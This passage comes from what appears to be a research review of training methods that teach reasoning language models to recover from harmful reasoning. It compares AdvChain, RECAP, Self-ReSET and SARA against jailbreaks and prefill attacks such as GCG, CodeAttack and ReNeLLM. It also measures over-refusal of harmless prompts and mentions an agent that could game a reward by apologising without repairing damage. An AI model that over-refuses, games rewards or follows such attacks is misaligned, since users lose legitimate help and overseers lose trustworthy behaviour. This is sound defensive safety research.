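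Reinforcement learning normally discourages such slips, because they lead to unsafe answers more often than safe reasoning does. But this effect weakens as the model gets better at recovering. Suppose safe answers earn a reward of 1 and unsafe answers earn 0, a fifth of attempts slip, and all the others end in safe answers. If the model recovers from 20% of slips, the average reward is 0.84 overall and 0.20 after a slip, a difference of 0.64. If it recovers from 95%, the averages are 0.99 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores some of the difference, but the average penalty for a slip is still less than a quarter of what it was at 20% recovery. DAPO would also discard about 85% of these prompts, because all 16 attempts at them would succeed.

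Training that rewards only the answer does little to stop a model from slipping into harmful reasoning if the model already recovers well, whether or not the training supplies harmful openings. This would explain why Sel, Keshava and colleagues' training improved recovery much more than it reduced violations. One remedy is to reward the model for recognising harm early, as SARA does.

### How many extra slips recovery can make up for

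The slip-and-recovery formula can be used to estimate roughly how much exposure to harmful reasoning could raise the slip rate before it cancelled the benefit of training. In the earlier example, a 20-step trace with a 2% slip rate and no recovery had a 33% chance of ending in harmful reasoning. If training raises the recovery rate to 30% per step, the slip rate would have to rise to about 15%, roughly seven times the original rate, before that chance returned to 33%.

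That margin is too large, because untrained models already recover some of the time. If the recovery rate is 10% before training, the chance of a harmful ending is 15%, and raising recovery to 30% brings no net benefit if the slip rate rises to about 5.4%. In long traces, the result depends mostly on the ratio between the two rates, so if training triples the recovery rate, the slip rate can almost triple before the benefit disappears.

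The margin also applies only if recovery improves on all prompts. The next table shows what would happen if training raised the slip rate to 5% on all prompts but improved recovery only on prompts like those in training.

| Situation | Slip rate | Recovery rate | Chance of a harmful ending after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| After training, familiar prompt | 5% | 30% | 14% |
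| After training, unfamiliar jailbreak | 5% | 10% | 32% |

With these invented numbers, a developer who tested only familiar prompts would see a small improvement and miss that the model had become twice as likely to fail on new attacks. Jailbreaks unlike the training data are therefore the most useful test of the objection. AdvChain, RECAP and Self-ReSET all improved on such jailbreaks, so any rise in their slip rates on those tests must have been too small to outweigh their gains.

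The traces may also change a lot while the final answers stay safe. At the 15% slip rate, 96% of 20-step traces would contain at least one harmful step, compared with 33% at a 2% rate. This matters wherever users can read the trace, because a harmful plan is just as usable when a refusal follows it.

### Signs of extra slips in trained models

To measure the slip rate directly, researchers would need to label the steps of traces that models write from ordinary prompts, before and after recovery training. The main experiments on recovery training mostly measure other things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, measure the recovery rate among flagged traces. The share of all traces that their guard flags would be a simple measure of slips.

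The clearest indirect evidence comes from the supervised stage of Zhang, Chi and colleagues' reset-token method. After that stage, the models almost never reset on plain harmful prompts, so their rate of unsafe replies to those prompts mainly reflects how often they begin a harmful reply and continue it. The table compares these models with models given ordinary supervised training on the same data.

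| Model and training | Unsafe replies, plain prompts | Successful prefill attacks | Resets on plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 10.6% | 53.3% | – |
| Gemma, with resets | 9.0% | 22.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama, ordinary | 5.3% | 85.6% | – |
| Llama, with resets | 4.8% | 25.2% | 0.2% |

Prefills became much less effective, and unsafe replies to plain prompts didn't become more common. Masked exposure can therefore teach a chat model to recover without making it give unsafe replies more often. The models also stayed somewhat safer than their baselines when tests suppressed the reset and backtracking tokens, which supports the same conclusion.

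The evidence for reasoning models is less reassuring. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of SARA, adding misleading prefills to training made models recognise harm 4 to 16 points less often in ordinary traces. This is the closest evidence to a measured rise in harmful reasoning, although a model can fail to recognise harm without reasoning harmfully. The drop may also have come from less practice at starting a trace unaided, rather than from the content of the prefills, because half the prompts in those runs had prefills.

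Peng and colleagues tracked safety throughout RECAP's training. On WildJailbreak, where the test supplies no opening, DAPO was ahead at first, as they would expect from a method that trains only on ordinary prompts. RECAP kept improving after DAPO slowed down, and eventually overtook it by a clear margin. If exposure to harmful reasoning made slips steadily more common without an equal gain in recovery, RECAP should have fallen further behind.

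If AdvChain's training teaches harmful reasoning, the effect should be easiest to see in a model that already refuses direct requests, because recovery has little to fix there and new slips should stand out. Qwen3-4B, the best candidate, gave harmful answers to 2.5% of HarmBench's requests after STAR-1's clean training and to 4.0% after AdvChain. STAR-1 also did slightly better on StrongREJECT. These differences are in the direction the objection predicts, but they amount to only a few answers, and the two methods tied at 0.7% on WildJailbreak's direct requests.

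Even if slips do become more common, the answers may stay safe, as they mostly did when SEAR rewarded harmful traces.

### Whether the protection survives more training

The DANGERLENS experiment also raises the worry that exposure to harmful reasoning could make a model easier to corrupt later, even if it behaves well now. None of the main experiments in AdvChain, RECAP or Self-ReSET involve fine-tuning the finished models on harmful data. Zhang, Chi and colleagues set the problem aside for the reset token. They note that an attacker with the weights could simply fine-tune the model, and that protecting open models against this is an unsolved problem.

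The closest evidence comes from harmless fine-tuning of chat models that had been trained on recovery examples, and it is mixed. After this fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues' model kept more of its safety than the original model did, while Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' Gemma lost most of its resistance to prefills. The original Gemma had almost no resistance to long prefills to begin with, so that loss doesn't show that exposure to harmful content made the model more fragile.

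Researchers could test this with Yang, Yan and colleagues' procedure by taking models trained with RECAP and with DAPO on the same prompts, fine-tuning both on the same 200 harmful answers, and comparing how quickly each starts giving harmful answers. Adding models trained with AdvChain, with and without masked temptations, would show whether learning to write the harmful words affects the result. If the DANGERLENS result carries over, the unmasked version should start giving harmful answers first. It might not carry over, because AdvChain's models learn to argue against the harmful step immediately after writing it, which the exposed Qwen models never learned to do.

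## How large the gain is when the experiments are set side by side

The measured gain from recovery training depends on the baseline. When a paper compares RECAP or Self-ReSET with training on the refusal-only dataset STAR-1, the training algorithm, the prompts and the exposure to harmful steps all differ. A comparison with DAPO on the same prompts keeps the algorithm fixed, so the difference comes mostly from the supplied harmful steps. Papers often print both comparisons in one table, and the gains can be very different.

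### Recovery training or reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues trained the same models with STAR-1, with reinforcement learning alone and with RECAP, so the effect of training on prefills can be separated from that of reinforcement learning. With the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the share of safe answers to StrongREJECT's prefilled requests was 47% after STAR-1, 93% after reinforcement learning without prefills and 99% after RECAP. Training on prefills therefore accounts for only 6 points of RECAP's 52-point lead over STAR-1. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 88%, 99.8% and 99.4%, so training on prefills added nothing.

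However, their STAR-1 baseline was weak. STAR-1 training left the larger model slightly less safe than no training, perhaps because they trained only a small set of added weights, and for one epoch instead of the five that Wang and colleagues used. The gain from reinforcement learning would probably be smaller against a stronger STAR-1 model.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included supervised fine-tuning on RECAP's own training set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score on StrongREJECT was 73% after supervised fine-tuning, 97% after DAPO and almost 100% after RECAP. On WildJailbreak, the scores were 72%, 73% and 89%. Reinforcement learning therefore produced most of the improvement on StrongREJECT's direct requests, but nearly all of the improvement on WildJailbreak came from the misleading openings. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the openings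 accounted for about two thirds of the improvement on WildJailbreak.

Low over-refusal seems to come mainly from reinforcement learning. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the three models trained on STAR-1 answered 74% to 88% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With reinforcement learning, models answered 91% to 98.5% under DAPO, 94% to 96% under RECAP and 96% to 98% under Self-ReSET. Half of the prompts in the reinforcement learning runs were harmless, and the reward penalised refusing them, which probably explains most of the difference.

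The results for mathematics are similar. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 60% to 46% after STAR-1, but it stayed at 60% after DAPO and was 62% after either recovery method. Anyone who compared the recovery methods only with STAR-1 would credit them with benefits that DAPO provides too.

AdvChain's comparison with STAR-1 keeps the algorithm fixed, because both use supervised fine-tuning. But Zhu and colleagues did not test DAPO or any other reinforcement learning method, so their results can't show whether a developer would do better with AdvChain or with DAPO.

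### RECAP's lead over DAPO in two papers

Peng and colleagues summarise RECAP's gains over DAPO as 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness. These figures are averages of relative increases. In percentage points, the average gains are 10, 15 and 6. Nearly all of the 10-point gain on direct harmful requests comes from requests with a harmful prefill.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt RECAP as a baseline for Self-ReSET. The table compares the two papers' results, including an experiment in which Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a newer model that was already fairly safe. The WildJailbreak columns show safety scores, and the gains are RECAP's score minus DAPO's in percentage points. On XSTest, a positive number means fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

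| Paper and model | WildJailbreak, DAPO | WildJailbreak, RECAP | WildJailbreak gain | Fortress gain | XSTest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP paper, distilled Llama 8B | 72.9 | 88.8 | +15.9 | +18.0 | +13.9 |
| RECAP paper, distilled Qwen 14B | 77.6 | 91.7 | +14.1 | +12.3 | 0.0 |
| RECAP paper, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 90.7 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +18.9 |
| Self-ReSET paper, distilled Llama 8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | +5.2 | +7.3 | +3.2 |
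| Self-ReSET paper, distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | +4.4 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Self-ReSET paper, Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −2.3 |

On average, RECAP's lead on WildJailbreak is 13 points in its own paper and 2 in the retest. On Fortress, its lead is 13 points in the paper and 3 in the retest. The distilled Llama model is the only one that both teams trained, and its gain on WildJailbreak was two thirds smaller in the retest.

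RECAP's lower WildJailbreak score on Qwen3-8B may be due to chance, since the 2.6-point difference corresponds to 6 or 7 of the 250 prompts in the retest. But RECAP also scored slightly lower than DAPO on the other three jailbreak sets, so there is no sign of a gain on that model.

### Why the papers disagree

Two differences between the papers could account for most of the gap on WildJailbreak for the Llama model. One is that the retest used a yes-or-no reward. In Peng and colleagues' tests, replacing graded safety scores with yes-or-no labels cut RECAP's lead from 15.9 to 9.3 points.

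The judges also differ. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o on WildJailbreak, and the retest used Llama Guard 3. Before any safety training, the same Llama model gave unsafe answers 76% of the time in Peng and colleagues' tests and 51% in the retest. If Llama Guard missed a third of the unsafe answers, every gap between methods would also shrink by a third, and the 9.3-point lead would become about 6 points, compared with the 5.2 measured in the retest.

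This explanation doesn't work for Fortress. The untrained Llama model did worse there in the retest (48% instead of 61%), so by the same reasoning RECAP's lead should have grown. With the yes-or-no reward, it shrank from 11 points in the original paper to 7 in the retest.

The choice of judge does not always affect the gain much. On the 250 responses that Peng and colleagues also had people rate, RECAP led DAPO by about 11 points whether the scores came from people or from any of three automated judges.

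The Llama model trained with DAPO also gave fewer unsafe answers in the retest than in the original paper, so RECAP had fewer to remove. On WildJailbreak, RECAP removed 58% of DAPO's unsafe answers in the original paper and 43% in the retest. These percentages are closer than the gains of 15.9 and 5.2 points. On the distilled Qwen model, however, DAPO left many unsafe answers, and RECAP removed only 15% of them.

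#### The openings and the prompts

The source of the misleading openings probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Both teams took them from the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, used the same length and attached them to half of the prompts. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, Peng and colleagues replaced these openings with ones from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family, and the score on WildJailbreak fell only from 90.7% to 89.9%.

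How the teams selected the openings could matter more. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard to pick unsafe traces, a step that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't mention. The model that wrote the openings answers over a third of StrongREJECT's requests safely by itself, so without selection, some of its openings would probably have been safe. In Peng and colleagues' ablation, training with safe openings gave worse results than training with none.

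The training prompts and the length of training also differed. Peng and colleagues made one pass through 5,000 prompts, most of them mathematics problems. The retest made six passes through 3,000 safety and helpfulness prompts, some from WildJailbreak's training data. Training on the WildJailbreak prompts may have made DAPO a stronger baseline on the WildJailbreak test. Repetition could also have weakened RECAP, because its openings never change. By the later passes, the model may have recovered from many of them on every attempt, and DAPO's algorithm discards prompts on which every attempt succeeds.

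#### Stronger models and rival teams

Another explanation, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, is that fixed openings help less as models get better at reasoning. Their results on three models fit this, since RECAP's lead shrinks as the untrained model's mathematics score rises. But Peng and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B, also a strong reasoning model, RECAP removed about half of DAPO's unsafe answers, a share not much smaller than on their two older models. Three models in one paper are too few to establish the trend, especially when another paper has a counterexample.

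Who ran each test also matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues were developing a competing method and ran RECAP with Self-ReSET's algorithm settings, which may not suit RECAP best.

The same concern applies to the DAPO baseline in the RECAP paper. It answered only 72% of XSTest's harmless prompts on Qwen3-4B and 78% on the Llama model, while DAPO in the retest always answered at least 91%. RECAP's large gains in helpfulness on those two models may therefore be due more to a poor baseline than to recovery training. Self-ReSET's leads over DAPO, 7 to 21 points on WildJailbreak, were also measured by the team that developed it, and they could shrink if another team ran the comparison.

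For a model that neither team has tried, any gain from RECAP between zero and about 15 points on jailbreaks would be consistent with these results.

### Direct requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests

Training on clean supervised data can match or beat recovery training on direct requests. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, STAR-1 scored 98.1% on StrongREJECT, compared with 95.8% for RECAP and 97.5% for Self-ReSET. STAR-1's lead was larger on HarmBench, where it scored 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for RECAP and 85.1% for Self-ReSET.

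Recovery training does better on jailbreaks, but not in every comparison. Self-ReSET beat STAR-1 on all four jailbreak sets with all three models, by 2 to 20 points. RECAP beat STAR-1 on all four sets with the Llama model, by 4 to 12 points. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP and STAR-1 were about level. With Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 beat RECAP on three of the four sets, including by 10 points on Fortress.

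Some of RECAP's largest gains over DAPO are on attacks very different from its training data. Peng and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as code to complete, and on ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside a harmless scenario. They also used GCG to search for a string that makes the model begin its reasoning with agreement. The table gives safety scores.

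| Attack | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, request stored as a string | 29.8% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
| CodeAttack, request stored as a list | 21.9% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| CodeAttack, request stored as a stack | 16.2% | 51.9% | 78.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.9% | 61.2% | 84.0% |
| GCG | 30.2% | 71.0% | 88.1% |

RECAP's lead ranges from 17 to 27 points, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to continue from the kind of prefill used in its training. But this evidence comes from one model and from RECAP's developers, and RECAP still gave unsafe answers to 12% to 21% of these attacks.

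The results are less favorable on harmless requests that look more suspicious than XSTest's. Zhou and colleagues used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that strong models often refuse. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 68% of them before training, 67% after RECAP and 50% after STAR-1. RECAP avoided STAR-1's loss of helpfulness but didn't fix the existing over-refusal. SARA raised the figure to 91%, even though the reward it adds for the reasoning trace applies only to harmful requests. The 14-billion-parameter model showed no such gain. It answered 98% of the prompts before training, 99.6% after RECAP and 97% after SARA.

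### The experiments in one table

The next table compares each experiment with its closest matched baseline. Gains are increases in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, with a range or pair of values where a paper tested more than one model. The column for prompts without a prefill shows results on WildJailbreak, except for the SARA paper, which used harmful prompts from SafeChain. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest, and a negative number means fewer refusals.

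| Experiment | Source of the harmful step | Training algorithm | Baseline | Gain without a prefill | Gain with a prefill | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvChain | Invented by a teacher model | Supervised fine-tuning | STAR-1 | +3 to +16 | +4 and +45 | −14 and −24 |
| RECAP, own paper | Fixed reasoning from a small model | Reinforcement learning | DAPO | +10 to +16 | +18 to +19 | −19 to 0 |
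| RECAP, Self-ReSET paper | Fixed reasoning from a small model | Reinforcement learning | DAPO | −3 to +5 | −3 to +24 | −3 to +2 |
| RECAP, SARA paper | Fixed reasoning from a small model | Reinforcement learning on a few added weights | The same without prefills | 0 | 0 and +6 | Not reported |
| Self-ReSET | The model's own recent reasoning | Reinforcement learning | DAPO | +7 to +21 | +32 to +43 | −7 to +2 |

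The gains are usually largest with a prefill, but each paper used its own prefills. AdvChain's closely resemble its training data. The Self-ReSET paper used the first 500 tokens of unsafe traces that each model wrote before training. These prefills favour Self-ReSET because it trains on the model's own mistakes.

AdvChain's drop in over-refusal also looks better than it should compared with the others, because its baseline was trained on no harmless examples, while every DAPO baseline was trained on many.

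None of these papers tests AdvChain against RECAP or Self-ReSET, but the methods can be compared indirectly because the AdvChain and Self-ReSET papers both include a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model trained on STAR-1 and use Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. In the AdvChain paper, AdvChain cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak by about half compared with STAR-1, from 17% to 9%. In the Self-ReSET paper, Self-ReSET cut them by about two thirds, from 25% to 9%, and RECAP didn't cut them.

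That would put Self-ReSET ahead of AdvChain and both ahead of RECAP on this model, but the comparison is unreliable. The untrained model gave unsafe answers to 26% of the WildJailbreak prompts in one paper and 52% in the other, even though both papers used the same judge. The teams must have differed in which prompts they drew, how they sampled answers or how they applied the judge. They also trained their STAR-1 models with different settings.

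### Larger models and agents

All of these results come from open models that are small by current standards. AdvChain's largest model has 7 billion parameters, Self-ReSET's has 8 billion and RECAP's has 14 billion. Mao and colleagues tested their supervised method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and keeping the harmful step gave no advantage at that size. Zhou and colleagues list larger models, other model families, closed models and tool use as gaps in their work.

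Newer models may have less to gain on plain requests. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B answered 99% of StrongREJECT's requests safely even with a harmful prefill, and Gemma 4 8B answered 97%. Both were more vulnerable on 500 harmful prompts from SafeChain, where the prefill lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 91% to 83% and Gemma's from 72% to 66%. The team had not trained either model with RECAP or SARA, so these figures show only how much room there is for improvement.

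Most of the tests also use single requests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that AdvChain corrects reasoning within one turn, while a real attacker may build up to a harmful request over several. Few of the attacks were designed specifically to defeat recovery training. The GCG attack on RECAP, for instance, searched only for a string that makes the model start by complying, not one that also keeps it from objecting later.

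Recovery is harder for agents, which act through software tools. A chat model that notices a mistake in its reasoning can still refuse, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study what an agent should do next. Their benchmark, BackBench, has 50 computer tasks that test whether an agent can return from a harmful state to a safe one. They asked people what matters in a good recovery, then built a reward model from the answers. The agent proposes several recovery plans and the reward model ranks them.

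Human evaluators rated the resulting recoveries higher than those of the basic agent and those of a version guided by a written rubric. The gain comes from choosing among plans at run time, so it doesn't show whether training an agent on harmful states would help. It does suggest that agents should be judged on more than whether their final answer is safe, since some recoveries repair more of the damage than others.

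In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to prevent harm by planning, checking whether the next step is safe, and then either acting or refusing. Their method, MOSAIC, uses reinforcement learning on comparisons between pairs of complete attempts. It reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% and raised refusals of harmful tasks by over 20% under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved.

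MOSAIC resembles AltTrain's fixed safety check more than RECAP's practice at recovering. Researchers could test whether recovery training adds any benefit for agents by starting some of MOSAIC's training attempts just after a harmful action and comparing the result with ordinary MOSAIC on the same tasks. The reward would have to depend on the state of the computer as well as the agent's final message, because otherwise an agent could earn the full reward by apologising without repairing the damage.
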